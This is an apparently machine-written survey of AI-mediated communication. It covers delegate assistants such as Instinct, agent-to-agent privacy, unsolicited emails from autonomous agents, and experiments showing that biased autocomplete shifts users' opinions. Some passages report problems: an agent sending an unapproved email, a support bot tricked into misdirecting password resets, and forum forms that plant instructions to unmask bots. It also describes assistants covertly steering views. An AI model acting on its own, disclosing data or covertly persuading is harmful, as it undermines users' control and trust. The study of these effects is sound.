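# When AI assistants speak for people: effects on opinions, human exchange and trust

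## How an assistant comes between two people

In AI-mediated communication, people communicate through some medium, and a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of a participant to serve that person's goals. Most later research uses this definition, which comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020). The term covers spelling correction, the ready-made replies that Gmail offers under an incoming email, and programs that read a person's messages, answer them and arrange meetings without asking.

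Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made the far end of that range common. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length paper from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, and think these could change how people communicate, coordinate and negotiate. An assistant is any AI system that helps a particular person communicate by suggesting, writing, summarising or sending messages. The person it represents is its principal, the economics term for someone who delegates some authority to an agent.

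Hancock and colleagues' definition of AI-mediated communication excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because the machine represents nobody else. It also excludes the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between AI as a mediator and AI as the party one talks to. But if someone asks a chatbot about rent control and repeats the answer to a colleague, the colleague has heard the chatbot's view even though neither conversation is AI-mediated under the definition. Relaying means passing on what someone else said, and both people and machines do it.

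When both sides have an assistant, a message goes from person A to A's assistant, then to B's assistant, then to person B. Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025), in *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, built a prototype chat system on a chain of this shape. In their example Alice types that she went to a cinema yesterday. An agent on her side extracts a fact with a date attached and passes it to an agent on Bob's side. That agent stores the fact and later, when the conversation offers an opening, tells Bob about the trip in the first person, as if it were Alice. (Each agent in this system plays the absent friend, where an ordinary assistant serves the person in front of it, but the message takes the same route.)

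In older theories of communication, a sender puts a meaning into words and leaves things out, and the receiver fills them in. Misunderstanding arises when the receiver fills them in wrongly. When assistants come between the two people, software does some of the leaving out and filling in. Aoyama and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a designer could have one agent remove the anger from a political argument and the other deliver what remains in a sympathetic tone.

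### Three degrees of involvement

Hancock and colleagues distinguish between magnitude, which is how much an AI changes a message, and autonomy, which is how much it works without the sender's supervision. Three combinations of the two matter for most purposes.

AI can take on more or less of an exchange between two people. In the most limited role, it suggests corrections or phrases, which the writer accepts or ignores. In a larger role, it writes the message and the person approves it. In the largest, it conducts the exchange alone. It reads and answers messages, asks questions and makes agreements, and the principal, the person it acts for, is told the outcome. An assistant that acts without asking for approval at each step is a delegate. When delegates act for both sides, AI both writes and receives the messages, and the people they act for may read little of the exchange. This is a machine-to-machine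 exchange. Companies such as Instinct already sell assistants that contact each other.

The AI's role in writing a message is a matter of degree. Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, place the roles that students give to AI on a scale that runs from corrector through polisher, composer and advisor to deliberator, which works out what to say as well as how to say it. Somewhere along this scale, the writer switches from having the AI review their text to reviewing text the AI wrote. The recipient may not notice, since the human still appears to be the source. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) calls AI in that position a "co-author", to distinguish it from AI that people talk to directly.

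People can give an assistant more or less freedom to act without asking. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, imagine an assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. It might reasonably move a routine appointment unprompted, but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. The assistant saves no work if it asks about everything, but if it never asks, it will eventually do something the person would have refused.

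### Ana's message to Ben

In a fictional example, Ben has found a two-bedroom flat, available from March, and asks Ana to share it. Ana likes Ben but is unsure, because she has never lived with a friend and may need to spend some weeks at home when her mother has an operation in the spring.

She types to her assistant: "Thank Ben, I like the flat, not sure though, might have to be at my mum's in spring. Be nice." She leaves out her unease about living with a friend, because an instruction to software does not call for it. Had she written to Ben herself, she might have realised after three sentences that this was the real difficulty. Ren and Cho describe this loss more generally, saying that the prompt absorbs the planning a writer otherwise does before and during drafting.

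Ana's assistant writes: "Hi Ben! Thank you so much for thinking of me. I love the flat and I'd be really happy to share it with you. I just have a few family things to sort out in spring first. Talk soon!" The assistant has added that Ana would be happy to share. It has also left out the mother, which Ana may well prefer, and replaced "not sure" with a few things to sort out first, so Ana's doubt about whether to share now reads as a question of when. Ana finds the draft warmer than what she would have written, and sends it.

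Only Ben could have noticed a further loss. He has known Ana for six years and knows that when she says "not sure" she usually means no, but the draft would suit any friend who had offered anyone a flat. Ren and Cho make the same point about students' emails, which the system addresses to a generic professor even though the real professor has a history with the student.

Ben has forty unread messages and asks his assistant to summarise them. It shortens Ana's to "Ana wants to share the flat; family matters to settle first." This leaves out the thanks and the word "spring", which is when the lease begins, but it is a reasonable summary of the text the assistant received. Ben's assistant didn't have Ana's original instruction, so even a perfect summary could not have restored the doubt she expressed there.

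That evening Ben tells a friend, "Ana's in, we move in March." The friend, who had half hoped for the room, starts looking elsewhere. Ben made this last change himself, adding a date and dropping the condition. People changed each other's words like this long before there were assistants, but the text Ben relied on had already lost Ana's hesitation. If they had talked by phone, he would have heard her pause and could have asked about it.

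An assistant could also mislead Ben while saying only true things. It could tell him only that Ana likes him and likes the flat, which is true. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change what a recipient decides even when every disclosed fact is true. If Ana and Ben had left the matter to delegates, his might have asked for a starting date, and hers might have seen that her calendar was empty in March and proposed March 1. Ana and Ben would then have had an agreement before either had read any of the exchange.

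All of this is avoidable. Ana's assistant could open with the fact that she is undecided, or ask her whether Ben should know about her mother, and Ben's assistant could flag the answer as a maybe. Ren and Cho suggest a tool that asks who the message is for, and what the relationship is, before it drafts anything. The example shows where a message can change, but experiments are needed to find out how often real assistants change it, and in which direction.

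### What a message is evidence of

Apart from its content, a message can matter because it shows that the sender took trouble, knows the reader, or cares. Economists and biologists call such evidence a signal, and a signal is credible to the extent that it takes time, effort or other resources to produce, or is hard to fake. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to counterfeit. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that the work of putting a feeling into words is itself evidence of the feeling. On a mental health forum, according to *PeerPen* (2026), a reply can also show the person who posted that someone has read their post, thought about it and chosen to spend time on it. If a tool can produce equally good words without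 that effort, the words no longer show that anyone made it. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines this problem in job applications.

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, the philosopher Battisti (2025) discusses Jamie, who uses ChatGPT to write the messages that end a quarrel with a partner, Kia. Battisti doubts that lack of effort is the main problem, since some people apologise well with hardly any effort and wrong nobody, and someone insecure about words may even show commitment by seeking help. Telling Kia about ChatGPT would not remove the discomfort either. Battisti's explanation is that partners owe each other some things for which only the result counts, and others that they must do themselves. One partner can pay a gardener to mow the lawn, but paying a psychologist to console the other after a sister's death would fail, even if the psychologist did it better.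 An apology is also something a partner must do personally. Jamie has to go through the thinking and feeling that produce it, and the result has to fit the person Kia knows. A model trained on all of Jamie's old messages might produce an apology that fits, but Jamie would still not have done the thinking.

It is less clear whether a reply about a flat should be delegated. For Battisti, that depends on what the people in a relationship can reasonably expect of each other. This seems right, and it also means that no general list of delegable messages will settle the question.

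### Three claims

The common worry about assistants contains at least three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Assistants shape people's views, and people repeat those views as their own.
2. Exchange between people loses what made it worth having.
3. People trust each other less.

The claim about views can apply to one person or to a whole society. For one person, Ana has told Ben she would be happy to share, and begins to think so. For a society, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people meeting culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that select, interpret and personalise it. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) considers the fear that an assistant, acting for a company with its own interests, might gradually nudge users into beliefs that are not of their own making. He replies that nobody's beliefs are wholly of their own making,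 and that the Church had a pervasive and far more restrictive influence over ordinary Europeans for centuries. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks outside influence is new, but it leaves open how strongly an assistant influences its user, which researchers can measure.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that AI may displace people as the partners with whom others develop, contest and refine their beliefs. Ben might have changed Ana's mind, but they never had that conversation. This could also affect people's views, since a belief is easier to keep when nobody contests it. Danaher discusses a related argument from the philosopher Evan Selinger, that some messages are valuable because the sender is consciously thinking of the recipient, and that automation removes this. Danaher finds the argument formidable but narrow, because other messages, such as a text reporting a safe arrival, are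 valuable for the news they contain. People also often answer "I love you" by reflex without any assistant, so anyone who objects to automated messages needs to explain why these automatic replies are acceptable.

The claim about trust depends heavily on what people believe about one another. In the worst case Hancock and colleagues describe, false and manipulative messages become so easy to produce that people can rely on little except face-to-face conversation. Purcell and colleagues point out that the pessimistic forecast assumes that people mind secret use of AI, expect others to use it, and expect them to use it irresponsibly. Because these assumptions concern attitudes and expectations, trust could fall in a group where hardly anyone has an assistant and survive in one where everyone has one but nobody suspects it. In the second group, opinions might shift a long way towards the assistants'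 without any loss of trust.

### Messages people would rather not write

Much communication is a chore. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes the everyday work of finding people, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements as a burden of modern life, which economists call transaction costs. Obadia hopes that AI agents will act as faithful representatives and make this work much easier. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people readily delegate scheduling and translation entirely. People have long hired human intermediaries for similar reasons. Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral student quoted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, says an intermediary may be cheaper than doing the task oneself, may have expertise, or may have done the task many more times. On this view,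 AI agents would let more people afford an intermediary.

An assistant might also convey more of what a person means. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* agents that tell the neighbours' agents that the person they represent tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey. Few people would tell their neighbours all this themselves. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, argues that people also lose detail when they relay messages between assistants. In Liu's example, one engineer pastes an installation guide written by an AI assistant into a chat, another feeds it to a second assistant, and it takes three round trips to find out that the guide omitted a constraint. Liu calls this the porter problem, because the humans are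 carrying messages between machines, and would let the assistants exchange the details directly while people settle disagreements and authorise commitments.

Even in personal messages, some of the effort of writing is only an obstacle. *PeerPen* notes that not knowing how to begin can keep people from writing at all, and a supportive reply written with AI help may be better than no reply. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), some recipients see a friend's use of AI as a sign of real effort, while others see it as a shortcut.

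The case for handing messages to an assistant is strong when both people want only the outcome and the assistant accurately represents the person it speaks for. Krier concedes that an agent's model of that person would never be perfect, and an imperfect model could misread something like Ana's "not sure." In the same line, Ana also gave the assistant both the starting date, which is just scheduling, and the question of whether two friends should live together, which Ben would probably rather hear about from her.

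## Personal assistants that contact each other: the case of Instinct

Instinct, a personal assistant that became popular in August 2026, can do much of what Ana's and Ben's imaginary delegates did. It has its own phone number, email address and computer in the cloud, but no app. Users text it, call it or forward it emails, as they would with a human assistant. Noah Shinn, who founded the company in 2025, described the design in an interview that appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Shinn was raising money at the time, so he had a strong reason to choose examples that went well.

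Because Instinct has a computer, it can in principle do anything online that its user could do. Shinn gives the example of an unwanted subscription, which older budgeting software would list and recommend cancelling. Instinct opens the company's website, logs in, fetches the verification code from the user's email, cancels the subscription, and reports the saving. It also acts without being asked, and in another of Shinn's examples it phones the user because a contract in the inbox needs a signature within five minutes.

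Figures on how many people use Instinct are limited. Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) puts the number above 100,000 within weeks of an invitation-only launch. Huxiu reports growth of 10 to 11 percent a day in late September, which would double the number of users about once a week. No start-up sustains that rate for long, so a current total extrapolated from these figures would be a guess. Neither figure shows how many users have connected their assistant to someone else's.

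### How two assistants make an arrangement

Instinct opened its Trusted Person network, which connects users with each other, to all users in September 2026. According to Shinn, users connect only with people they trust and decide what each person's assistant may find out. Couples might share nearly everything, while a colleague's assistant might see only the user's free hours and the emails about a shared project. Users can withdraw any of these permissions later.

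Suppose two colleagues have connected in this way, and one texts Instinct asking it to set up a meeting with the other this week. The first colleague's assistant contacts the second's. The two assistants compare calendars, allow for travel and time zones, choose a time that suits both people and enter it in the calendar. The colleagues see only the result.

This exchange between assistants is hard to object to because the two calendars contain nearly everything the assistants need, but Ana's doubts were not in her calendar.

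Shinn also describes a group of about six friends whose assistants plan an outing for them every weekend. The assistants use the friends' free time, shared interests and recent Spotify listening to pick a small show or event that everyone might like. Once, the friends also had Instinct order a large Uber. Instinct planned a route past each home and told each friend when to come downstairs. According to Shinn, someone used to have to propose plans like this, and they often went no further than the group chat.

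The six friends presumably see more of each other this way, but they can no longer tell from a proposal to meet that a friend wanted their company. Instinct's founder probably wouldn't report whether they miss that.

Patrick O'Shaughnessy, who conducted the interview, extended the idea to personal recommendations. Someone looking for a home in a friend's part of town could have their Instinct ask the friend's Instinct which local places the friend likes, and the friend could open the relevant records for a day. The assistants would replace a conversation between friends, whereas in Shinn's examples they mostly replace logistics. The friend might never have recommended any of those places. An assistant that infers a preference from where someone spends money, and passes it on as that person's advice, may be relaying a view the person doesn't hold.

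The way the company earns money could affect what assistants propose. Shinn rejects advertising on the grounds that an agent cleverer than its user and paid for by advertisers could become a dangerous persuasion machine. Instinct is free to users, and Shinn would rather take a share of transactions, as Apple Pay does. That would remove the motive to steer people on behalf of advertisers, but leave a weaker motive to steer them toward activities that involve a purchase, such as a concert rather than a walk.

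### What one assistant may tell another

Permissions are easy to enforce when they concern whole categories of data. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, explains that developers now mostly protect privacy in the harness, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and controls what it can access. When a user asks to see their emails, the harness adds a condition to the database query so that it returns only that user's emails. The model cannot remove this condition, no matter what anyone says to it. As an example of failure, Hylak describes an AI support assistant at Meta that would send a password reset for any account to any address the requester gave. If the harness had filled in the account, the trick would not have worked.

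This protection fails when another person's assistant can question one's own. Hylak would be happy for a roommate's assistant to ask whether he had recently ordered dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both questions require access to the same list of orders, so a rule about the list must allow both or forbid both. The harness could ask Hylak about each question, but he expects people to get so many of these requests that they turn them all off. He concludes that the model will have to judge what is appropriate to tell whom, and that privacy will come to depend on agents' social skills.

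Shinn responds that Instinct raises an alarm and blocks the request if a connected assistant tries to use calendar access to reach anything else. He adds that such an attempt would damage trust between the two people as well as break a technical rule. This safeguard deals with an assistant that reaches outside its permitted category, but it does less for the dish soap problem, where the assistant asks something it shouldn't within that category. Even one of Shinn's own permissions, for emails relevant to a shared project, requires something to decide which emails are relevant.

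Some of these judgements would be hard even for a person. On September 15 a user named Luba Yudasina posted that she had told her Instinct to contact her boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise, and showed what his assistant then texted him. Hylak reproduces the post and lists surprise parties among the things an agent would need to understand. The surprise is difficult to handle because the boyfriend's assistant works for him, and a good assistant nearly always tells its user what people are planning for that user.

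A reader of Hylak's post asked what happens when one side's agent runs on a more advanced model than the other's. That difference matters more when the agents are negotiating than when the subject is dish soap.

An assistant can also act too soon. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting a reply to a company's press representative through Instinct, which sent the email while he was still working out what he wanted to say. The representative had no way of knowing that Bhatia had not decided to send it. No harm came of it, and he has since told Instinct to always ask first. Shinn describes a separate gatekeeping system that inspects actions before they take effect and can require the user to confirm them. Here, it either did not step in or did not classify an unfinished email as a risk.

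Shinn says ordinary users take two or three weeks to share a bank card, their email or their full calendar, and that about 80 percent of those who share at least one of these stay long term. He reads this as earned trust, but users may also stay because it is tiresome to leave a service that already holds their email. Bhatia finds Instinct very useful but worries that disconnecting a Gmail account does not delete the emails Instinct has stored, and that users must request deletion separately.

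### Never talking to family again

The best-known story about the network is at least mostly a joke. On September 19, a user named Aaron Via wrote on X that he had asked his Instinct to get his sister's Netflix code from her Instinct, and added, "Now i never have to talk to my family again." The post had 1.19 million views when Hylak copied it four days later.

Those views show that people found the post funny or alarming, but they are not evidence about families. Via did not mention whether his sister approved the request, or whether the two of them had spoken that week about anything else. Taken literally, the post describes the loss of one text message asking for a password, which few people would miss. Still, small requests may matter for more than their content. A brother who texts for a password may get an answer and then a question about how he is, which his sister would have no occasion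 to ask if the assistants had already settled the matter.

Other users report that Instinct helps them spend time with people rather than withdraw from them. Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter about financial technology, describes how its writer asked Instinct to book a family Sunday lunch after some weeks away, when getting everyone together was important. Instinct found the right local pub and handled its odd booking form, while the family members still dealt with one another directly.

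Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, gives a more mixed account, and probably the most informative one. She uses several personal agents, including Instinct. They keep her inbox nearly empty, remind her of appointments she used to neglect, and have got her out of the house more. They also suggest better outings for her, her husband and her friends than she would have come up with herself. In the past, she would see a poster for a Broadway play with an actor she loves and then miss the run.

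Yet she feels less interesting than before. She had expected to spend the time she saved on things she loves. Instead, she finds herself at ten in the evening with the television on, asking the agent what discounts she could get. She used to wander around Discord servers and Twitter, write to strangers who seemed interesting, and have coffee with some of them. Many of her meetings in person began that way. Now she types to machines for much of the day, and she is also alone when she teaches an agent her habits and preferences.

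In Desai's case, the agents seem to have increased contact with people she already knew and reduced the aimless browsing through which she met new ones. A survey of only how often she went out would show an improvement. Two of her podcast co-hosts expect this inward turn to pass, with people becoming sociable again without giving up the productivity. That is a guess, and Desai warns that she may not be typical.

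These are all anecdotes from early adopters who write publicly about technology. Nobody has yet measured how much human contact such exchanges displace. The company's records could not settle this, because they would include the messages between assistants but not people's phone calls to each other. A researcher would have to count how often pairs of people talk, by any means, before and after they connect, and compare them with similar pairs who have not connected. An invitation-only product is well suited to this, since the company could give some applicants their codes at random and make others wait a few months. The study would also need to record what the contact was about, because a family that sends fewer texts about passwords but has one more lunch together may not have lost anything.

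### Muse and Dots

Instinct's larger competitors could make such exchanges far more common. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). In December, OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse, buy things and send email through the accounts a user connects.

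Neither product is known to have an equivalent of the Trusted Person network. In October 2026 Muse had only code that named a feature to let users' assistants contact each other, and companies often write code for features they never release. A Dot that can send email could write to an address that another assistant reads. The two assistants would then be in contact without either owner having set permissions for the other.

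For now, these agents mainly change how people receive messages. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) describes giving Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet access to his email. Each morning they summarise what matters, and Muse keeps a running list of the messages he needs to answer, with any deadlines. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he largely stopped because the agents were good at picking out what mattered.

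Siegler still refuses to let AI agents write for him. He wants to know what they would tell people in his name and what they might commit him to, and he finds reviewing their drafts tedious. This is a coherent limit, but it protects his correspondents only from messages he did not write. Someone who writes to him personally may now get no answer because software judged that none was needed. His column proposes, half seriously, that they should blame the agent. Correspondents cannot check that excuse, and people who read a message and did not feel like replying will be able to use it too.

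### Emails from agents nobody knows

People who connect through Instinct at least know whose assistant is contacting them. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) published two unsolicited emails but could not tell whose assistant had sent either one.

The first email was signed "Tenner", and its author claimed to be an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model. Somebody had given it a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, get around identity checks, or claim to be human if anyone sincerely asked. According to the email, no identity check stopped it in twenty hours, because other defences stopped it first: puzzles meant to exclude bots, blocks on IP addresses belonging to data centres, minimum ages for accounts, and payment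 services that take days to pay out.

Tenner's main complaint is that websites refused it exactly as they would refuse an undeclared bot, even though it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted. Tenner argues in the email that this rewards concealment. The argument has some merit, but websites have little reason to give weight to a label that any bot can add, since spammers would also declare themselves if it got them better treatment.

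The second email, from another self-described autonomous agent, was about the defences themselves. Its sender had read the registration questions on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Of the 257 forums that required an application, eight included hidden or open instructions meant for machines. The form on the network's largest forum includes an instruction for bots to ignore the rest of the form and type the answer to 24 + 24. A person would skip that line, so an answer of 48 exposes a careless language model. The sender acknowledged that the trick works only on naive models.

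Schneier called the emails vaguely coherent and said that plenty of humans also write to him with random security problems. He could not tell from the text who had started either agent, or whether that person knew the agent was writing to him. The first email lists its operator's rules but does not name the operator. He also could not rule out that a person had dictated the message and added the story about autonomy to make it more interesting.

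In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes the same uncertainty about a sales pitch. On September 8, 2026, he received an email from "Christopher", an AI agent on iLands, a platform whose agents can have their own addresses and contact people. Christopher had seen Kgomo's publishing tool on the forum Hacker News. The email said the tool was competing with the wrong rival and offered a short paid memo on the subject. It also stated plainly that the sender was an AI and that "no is a complete answer".

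It bothers Kgomo that the criticism was specific enough to keep him reading. He can dismiss an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but a plausible argument about his own work takes time to assess, and he could not give that time to every agent that could write one. He also could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had done so on its own, or who would be responsible if he answered.

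He gives three more examples. Two agents wrote to the founder of a software product called DB Pro, one of them to sell competitor research for $20. A third, "Sam Ellis", introduced itself to the philosopher Toby Ord as an AI journalist and asked about other agents that email researchers for help or money. It said that a human operator reviews what it publishes. Kgomo points out that reviewing publications is different from approving each email to a stranger, so even this unusually full disclosure did not name anyone who had decided to contact Ord.

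Kgomo proposes that agents carry a verifiable record of whose authority they act on, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop them. This would be more useful to recipients than the label "AI", which all six of these senders already supplied, but it would not help with agents whose operators prefer to hide. Kgomo notes that his examples don't establish how many such emails there are. The sample is also skewed, because recipients would have taken an agent that wasn't identified as AI for an ordinary stranger and would have seen no reason to publish its email.

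## Writing assistants that change the writer's opinion

Autocomplete does much less than Instinct or Muse. In Gmail or Google Docs, it offers to finish a sentence, and the writer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Yet researchers know more about how it affects people's opinions than about how any newer agent does. They can build a copy, give it a bias, and compare people who use it with people who write without it.

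Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about three quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key.

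Half of the assisted writers used an assistant set to argue that social media is good for society, and the other half used one set to argue that it is bad. The researchers first steered the assistant with a hidden instruction before the writer's text, but when writers argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions followed them. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, human raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

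A separate group of 500 people labelled the posts sentence by sentence. By their labels, compared with unaided writers, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Haste explains part of this effect, since people paid a fixed sum for a short task have a reason to accept the assistant's suggestions. But participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, though about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

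Participants then answered a survey about their own views. Among those who wrote unaided, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. This is an attitude shift, a difference in stated opinion between people exposed to an AI's position and a comparison group. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small effects by the usual conventions. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so it can be used to compare results from different scales.

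The posts shifted more than twice as much as the writers' opinions, by about 0.5 standard deviations. On a real forum, the posts would therefore have made the writers' opinions look closer to the assistant's than they were.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and even the opinions they recalled leaned slightly towards the assistant's side. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the experiment could not show that any individual changed their mind.

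### Standardised tests and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, made that earlier measurement and covered more topics. Their paper, published in Science Advances in March, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The team preregistered both, recording its plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how each experiment worked.

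In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote without AI help. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

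People answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who had written with the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had written alone, roughly as if half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild "yes". The autocomplete also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 provided the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) gives an example from an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. The participant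 typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence to say that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

Participants who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position. Those who wrote unaided did not move, so neither the weeks that passed nor writing an essay can explain the change.

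Few people noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 10 percent of participants who seemed to share the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those who seemed to disagree with it. More than half of those who disagreed found the suggestions balanced, which is more surprising than people overlooking a bias they share. Perhaps this is because suggestions come one at a time. A single argument against fracking doesn't indicate bias, and a writer who is trying to finish a paragraph has little reason to count how many suggestions favor each side.

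### Are people persuaded by what they write?

Earlier psychology research had found that changing what people write can change what they think, and the team expected biased suggestions to work this way. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations.

One explanation is cognitive dissonance. People dislike holding an attitude that conflicts with what they have just written, and since the essay is finished, they adjust the attitude. Another is self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone with no settled opinion on standardised tests may conclude that they favour them after writing three paragraphs in support. The last is biased scanning. Writing an essay for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when the writer answers the survey.

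Ana's assistant told Ben that she would be happy to share a flat, and she could come to believe this in any of these ways. But these experiments tested suggestions that appear while a person is writing, and Ana only approved a finished draft. Approving a draft takes less involvement, so it might change her mind less, but a whole draft can contain a view she never considered.

The comparison with the list of arguments is the main evidence that writing matters. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude from it that assistants influence people partly by leading them to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. The result fits that conclusion, but it also fits others, because everyone in the experiment wrote an essay, including the people who read the list. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting arguments to a writer.

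A reader can skim a list of arguments, whereas autocomplete shows each argument when the writer has stopped typing. Autocomplete also fits each argument to the writer's own sentence, so an opinion suggested after "In my view" is already in the first person. If people pay more attention to arguments presented this way, autocomplete would be more persuasive than the list even if writing had no persuasive effect of its own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify the psychological mechanism.

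Another result counts against the simplest version of self-persuasion, in which people are persuaded by accepting the AI's words. About 30 percent of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet according to Dolan the shift occurred among them as well. (Williams-Ceci says, a little more loosely, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants.)

The writers may still have taken the assistant's ideas. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and showed each a replay of their session. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions. In the standard account of composition, a writer first searches memory for something to say, then puts it into words, and then judges the result. Suggestions interrupt the search because the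 software offers them when writers pause, which is often when they are still thinking. Writers then see a finished idea before they have one of their own, judge it and, if they broadly agree with it, develop it.

The interviewed writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Editing gives them control over the wording, but less over the choice of subject. Someone who was about to write about keeping in touch with relatives may read a suggestion about cyberbullying and write a paragraph on that instead, entirely in their own words.

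In the session records, topics were much more likely to appear in a writer's final essay if the writer had seen suggestions about them, even after Bhat and colleagues allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because a language model continues what is already on the page. Someone already moving towards the topic of cyberbullying will also see more suggestions about it. Still, the interviews and the records agree, and together they are good evidence that people can absorb the assistant's ideas without accepting its suggested text. It remains unclear whether people are persuaded by reading the ideas or by then writing them down.

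### Warnings that made no difference

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they wrote. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

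This surprised the team, since similar warnings have helped against misinformation. Warnings have also had some success with chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants in a short message that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before a conversation gives some protection.

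A warning's content seems to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and quoted its instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, while a simple label had little effect. But warnings do not always help in conversations either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues about conspiracy theories, the AI was not detectably less persuasive when participants knew it would try to change their minds.

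Autocomplete may be harder to guard against than a chatbot. Someone talking to a chatbot can treat its claims as an opponent's and look for flaws, while a writer mainly checks whether a suggestion works as the rest of the sentence. A writer warned about bias might reject more of the suggested wording but still write about the idea. No one has tested this explanation. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the suggestions.

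As a precaution, Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. If Bhat and colleagues are right that suggestions influence writers by arriving before they have finished thinking, this habit is sensible, and it would be easy to test.

### How much carries over to ordinary assistants

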